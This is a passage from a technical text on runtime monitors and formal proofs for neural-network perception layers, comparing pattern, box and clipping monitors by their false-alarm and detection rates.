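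An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. This cannot produce a forbidden output on an accepted input, but it can keep the system in its fallback.

### On/off patterns with a tolerance

Most published monitors are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs and come with no proof about the layers after the monitored one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes pattern and box monitors used for this purpose, along with methods that check whether several layers support the same decision. These monitors' alarm rates are still relevant here because an interface set of the same shape would reject the same inputs.

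Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the on/off states of one layer for every correctly classified training image, grouped by class. Each stored pattern fixes every monitored neuron, whereas the mined patterns leave some free. S is the union of all the stored patterns. In operation, the monitor checks whether the new image's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class.

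A binary decision diagram stores the patterns as a graph that tests one neuron at a time and branches on the result. Patterns that continue in the same way share the rest of their path, so the diagram can be much smaller than a list. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron.

A monitor that accepts only recorded patterns raises many false alarms, so it can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. The number of differing neurons is the Hamming distance. To allow a distance of 1, the program lets each neuron in turn take either value and combines the resulting patterns. From the single pattern 001, this gives 001, 101, 011 and 000. Each repetition increases the allowed distance by 1. The table shows the effect on ordinary validation images.

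| Network | Tolerance | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor also misses more errors. The digit network misclassifies 1.19% of the images. If the test used the usual 10,000 images, that is 119 errors, of which the monitor catches 82 with no tolerance, 44 at a tolerance of 1 and 19 at 2. In the stop-sign test, the number of errors caught barely falls as the tolerance rises, but the counts are too small to rely on. The percentages fit a test of just 240 images, with 11 alarms in the last row, 6 of them real errors.

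The diagram can also become too large to build. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question and let the others take any value. Henzinger and colleagues built the diagram for a layer of 40 neurons in 48 seconds, but ran out of memory (8 GB) on a layer of 84. For the traffic-sign network, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitored only a quarter of those 84 neurons.

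The main difficulty with tolerance for an interface is that it enlarges S, so the engineer must prove sufficiency again. In a layer of 40 neurons, a tolerance of 2 can add as many as 820 patterns for each recorded one. In the second layer of the running network, all five recordings have c on and d off. A tolerance of 1 also accepts the pattern with both neurons off, where the scores tie at zero and the property fails. A monitor that requires the exact pattern rejects every failure in the wide region, but one with a tolerance of 1 accepts 78% of them by area, and one with a tolerance of 2 accepts every input.

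Longer codes do not remove the problem if the tolerance has to grow with them. Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tried 24-bit codes in *TERMon* and accepted any code close to one of five typical codes. They needed a tolerance of 10 bits to keep false alarms low, but 27.1% of all possible codes are within 10 bits of any single typical code.

### Boxes and distances from boxes

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks whether the activations lie in any of the clustered boxes for the class the network predicted. On a laptop, it took about 2 seconds to monitor four layers for 10,000 digit images, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. On all four of their datasets, monitoring took less than a millisecond per image.

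A suffix proof can use the class-by-class arrangement. For each class, the verifier needs to consider only values that lie in that class's boxes and that the suffix assigns to that class, because the monitor rejects all others.

Henzinger and colleagues also added the test images to the data used to build the boxes. This removed the false alarms and often barely reduced the detection of unfamiliar images. However, they measured the false alarms on those same test images, so the result does not predict the false alarm rate on new images.

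A monitor can also reject values that resemble known mistakes. Wu and colleagues build a second set of boxes around the activations of training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the class. Removing these boxes from S leaves a sufficiency proof valid, because every remaining value was already in S.

Yahiaoui and colleagues score activations by either the number of neurons outside their ranges or the total distance outside them. An engineer can choose how many alarms to accept by setting a threshold on either score. A score of zero for the predicted class means that the activations lie inside one of that class's boxes. Raising the threshold above zero has very different consequences for a proof depending on which score is used.

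If the monitor allows one neuron outside its range, that neuron can take any value. In the running network, the input (1, 1) produces a = 0, which is outside its range, and b = 2, which is inside, so the monitor accepts an input on which the network fails. If the monitor instead limits the total distance to t, the accepted values form a slightly larger convex set around the box. This set passes sufficiency as long as t is below 0.18, because the worst case is to lower a from 1.3 while b stays at 2.8. The distance version is better for an interface, even if both versions detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well.

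Neither version accepts (1, 0.4) at a safe threshold. The engineer could accept it by lowering the bound on a to 0.6, but the box would then contain the unsafe pair (0.6, 2.8). Adding the requirement b − a ≤ 0.8 removes that pair, and the set passes the sufficiency check again. The new monitor performs one more subtraction per input and accepts 89% of the narrow region, up from 80%. It still rejects every input on which the network fails.

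### Monitors that allow for perturbations

Small changes in lighting can push activations just outside their recorded ranges and cause false alarms. Cheng found that enlarging the ranges with validation data was not enough to prevent these alarms on a laboratory race track. His alternative, the margin computed from bounds on the prefix's outputs, ensures that an input within a chosen distance Δ of a training input never raises an alarm. This guarantee does not cover other inputs or imply that the network's answer is right.

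The method also works for on/off patterns. If the bounds show that a neuron stays on for every perturbation of a training input, the stored pattern requires it to be on, and similarly for off. If the neuron could be either, the pattern allows both. A binary decision diagram can skip that neuron, so the program does not have to list every combination.

Loose bounds leave too many neurons free. For the recorded input (1.5, 0.2), the weighted sum behind c is 0.31. With Δ = 0.25, interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −0.04, so the pattern leaves c free and no longer passes sufficiency. The true minimum is 0.06, which a verifier with linear bounds would find. The pattern would then keep c on, and the suffix proof would still hold. Cheng used interval arithmetic, which is adequate for reducing alarms, but an engineer who also needs a suffix proof has good reason to use a more precise method.

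Cheng also describes a finer version that uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls in. These patterns can limit how large a value may be, which on/off patterns cannot. They also record which ranges occur together. If the monitor separates a at 1.4 and b at 2, it rejects the corner (0.6, 3.4) that made every box fail, because all the recordings on the narrow region with a below 1.4 have b below 2.

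At one image every 33 milliseconds, reducing the false alarm rate on the race track from 0.62% to 0.125% would lengthen the average time between false alarms from about 5 seconds to 26. Some of the other monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms, but they also raised few warnings of any kind. A low alarm rate therefore does not show that a monitor is useful, unless a suffix proof covers everything the monitor accepts.

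### Evaluations from 2026

Recent monitors detect damage to the network well but are much worse at detecting unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. Sateesan and Dushku tested a monitor for small devices on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 84% accuracy. For each image, the monitor computes two numbers that describe the input, three that describe the hidden activations, and three that describe the network's confidence. It raises an alarm if any of the eight falls outside its usual range for the predicted class. Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges so that about 1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

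| Condition | Share of images that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.03% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy almost unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Corrupted weights, accuracy down by 50–74 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 13.6% |
| Successful attacks with FGSM | 1.3% |
| Successful attacks with PGD | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images with the strongest change in contrast | 76.2% |
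| CIFAR-10 images with the strongest fog | 15.3% |

FGSM and PGD are standard methods for constructing adversarial examples. The attacker in this test did not know about the monitor, and one who knew might do even better. The results for corrupted weights come from 18 versions of the network taken from only three random sequences of faults, so the 18 results are not fully independent.

These detection rates would matter less for an interface with a suffix proof, because an accepted input could not produce a forbidden output even if it was an attack. But most of the eight numbers are too coarse for such a proof. For example, a limit on a layer's average activation still allows individual activations to be very large. The most useful number for a proof is the largest activation in the first fully connected layer. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, a limit on this number confines the layer's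 activations to a box, although the box is loose because all the neurons share one upper bound.

The monitor takes two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds, to accept or reject an input, and its decision logic occupies roughly 7% of a small programmable chip. These figures exclude computing the eight numbers, which the prototype does in software. The way the hardware stores the ranges does not change which inputs the monitor accepts, and in the tests the hardware's decisions always matched the original range check.

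To reduce false alarms further, Sateesan and Dushku combine results from several images. If the system responds only when at least four of the last six images raise an alarm, they calculate one false alarm per 9.2 million ordinary images, or one about every 84 hours at one image every 33 milliseconds. The calculation assumes that images are independent, but video frames are not. This rule suits a corrupted weight, which affects every image until someone repairs it, but not an interface, because the system would use up to three uncovered outputs in every six without responding.

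Yahiaoui and colleagues report how many ordinary images a detector would reject at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The table shows their best box-based result in each case.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images clearly different | Unfamiliar images similar to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22.4% | 66.2% |

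On ImageNet, the best competing method in their comparison needed to reject 16.5% and 59.8%, so boxes are not the only method with this problem. No system could hand over to its fallback that often. An engineer has to accept a much lower detection rate and cannot treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is familiar. A suffix proof helps because it guarantees that accepted inputs are safe with respect to one property, whether or not they are familiar.

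### Clipping activations into the set

A program can change an input's activations instead of rejecting the input. If S is a box, the program raises any value below its lower bound L to L and lowers any value above its upper bound U to U. The suffix then receives only values in S, so containment holds by construction. If S satisfies sufficiency, the network with this clipping gives a required output for every input.

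In the running example, the input (1, 1) produces the activations (0, 2), which clipping changes to (1.3, 2). The suffix then gives y1 = 0.25 and y2 = −0.25, so the property holds, although the original network violated it. The input (1, 0.4) keeps its class, but y1 rises from 0.02 to 0.37. Clipping does not affect inputs whose activations already lie in the box.

The guarantee applies to the clipped network, which may behave in undesirable ways. In this example, the clipped network can never predict the second class, which is acceptable only if the first class is always right. If the property applies only to one region, the program should clip only for inputs in that region. This is easy when formulas define the region. For an input class such as "roads bending right", the program would need a classifier to decide when to clip, and that classifier would sometimes be wrong.

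A verifier can analyse the clipped network like any other, because two ReLUs can express the clipping of a value v:

clip(v) = L + ReLU(v − L) − ReLU(v − U).

Other shapes are harder to enforce. If S also limits b − a, clipping a and b separately may leave the difference too large, so the program has to find a nearby point that satisfies all the limits together. For an on/off pattern, the program can turn a neuron off by setting it to zero, but it has to choose a positive value to turn one on.

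Chen, Li and Pattabiraman developed a clipping tool called Ranger to limit the effects of hardware faults, which can flip a single bit and turn a small activation into a huge one. Ranger runs the network on about 20% of the training data, records the largest value in each activation layer, and clips later values to that limit. It applies the same limit to certain operations that follow the layer, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In an example from the paper, a fault during max-pooling turns 2 into 1,026. The next activation layer's limit would reduce this only to 1,000, but the limit carried over from the previous layer reduces it to 10.

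Ranger was tested on eight networks by injecting thousands of random faults, using ten inputs per network that the network handled correctly without faults. In the six classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the predicted class from 14.92% to 0.44% on average. In the two networks that steer a car, it reduced the share that caused a large error from 24.98% to 0.49% in one and from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. It added 0.53% more computation on average.

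Without faults, clipping did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks on validation data. For VGG16, an image classifier, activations exceeded a limit in 5 of 50,000 cases. This is close to the average of at most three or four cases expected from the counting argument for sampled bounds, with 13 limits taken from 186,056 images.

Clipping activations to an interface set can reduce the network's accuracy. Ranger rarely changes activations because it uses one generous limit for a whole layer. In the running network, the same method would confine both a and b to values between 0 and 3.5, and this box contains unsafe pairs such as (0, 3.5). A set tight enough for a suffix proof would usually change more activations. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman note that lower limits can protect better against faults but reduce accuracy. The engineer should therefore measure accuracy again with the limits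 used in the proof.

### Rechecking after a change

Engineers often change a network or its interface after an alarm reveals a new kind of input. The table shows which results still hold when only one thing changes, assuming that sufficiency covers every value in S and that the monitor does not use the predicted class.

| Change | Containment | Sufficiency | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More permitted inputs | prove for the new inputs | still holds | measure again |
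| Larger S | still holds | prove for the added values | cannot rise |
| Smaller S | prove again | still holds | cannot fall |
| Retrained prefix | prove again | still holds | measure again |
| Retrained suffix | still holds | prove again | unchanged |
| Stricter required outputs | still holds | prove again | unchanged |

If the system relies on a monitor, there is no containment proof to repeat, but the alarm rate may change. Suppose retraining changes the first neuron of the running network to a = ReLU(1.1x1 − x2). The recorded input (3, −0.5), one of the five used to build the monitor, then produces a = 3.8, which is outside the box and raises an alarm. The suffix proof is still valid. The engineer can record the activations again and build a new box, which needs its own suffix proof.

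Small changes to the suffix can invalidate the proof, so even slight fine-tuning requires a new check. If retraining changes the weight of b in c from −0.2 to −0.22, the box still passes the sufficiency check, but at −0.25 it fails because the pair (1.3, 2.8) turns both c and d off.

Enlarging S requires less work, because the old proof still covers the old values. To lower the smallest permitted a from 1.3 to 1.2, the engineer only has to check the strip between those two values. Interval arithmetic gives c ≥ 0.04 and d = 0 on that strip, so the larger box passes.

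*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, which reuses the layer-by-layer sets from an earlier proof, also covers changes to the network itself. After fine-tuning, a verifier can check each layer separately by proving that it still maps the old set at its input into the old set at its output. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one layer fails its check, the engineer can skip some intermediate sets and check several layers together, which takes more computation but may be more precise.

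When only the permitted inputs change, the old set may still contain the neurons' new values. In the paper's example, the old proof allowed one neuron to reach 12. When the two inputs' upper limits rise from 1 to 1.1, an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies. Interval arithmetic gives a looser maximum of 12.4, which makes the old set seem too small.

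This worked because the old set was much larger than necessary. The neuron's true maximum on the original inputs is 6, so a box around recorded values would have had an upper bound of at most 6 and excluded the new value of 6.2. Boxes built from recordings are tight, which makes the first suffix proof easier but also makes the boxes more likely to need widening later.

A Lipschitz constant can also show that a property still holds after a small enlargement of the input region. Suppose the upper limit on x2 in the running network's narrow region rises from 0.4 to 0.41. Every new input is then within 0.01 of an old one. The first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so a and b each change by at most 0.02, and a − 0.4b falls by at most 0.028. It was at least 0.04 before, so it stays positive and the property still holds.

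The paper reports a test of this kind of reuse on a 1/10-scale car that follows a lane using camera images. In the best case, rechecking took 0.16% as long as the original proof. The saving depends on the old sets having room for the new values, so it may not be as large after every change.
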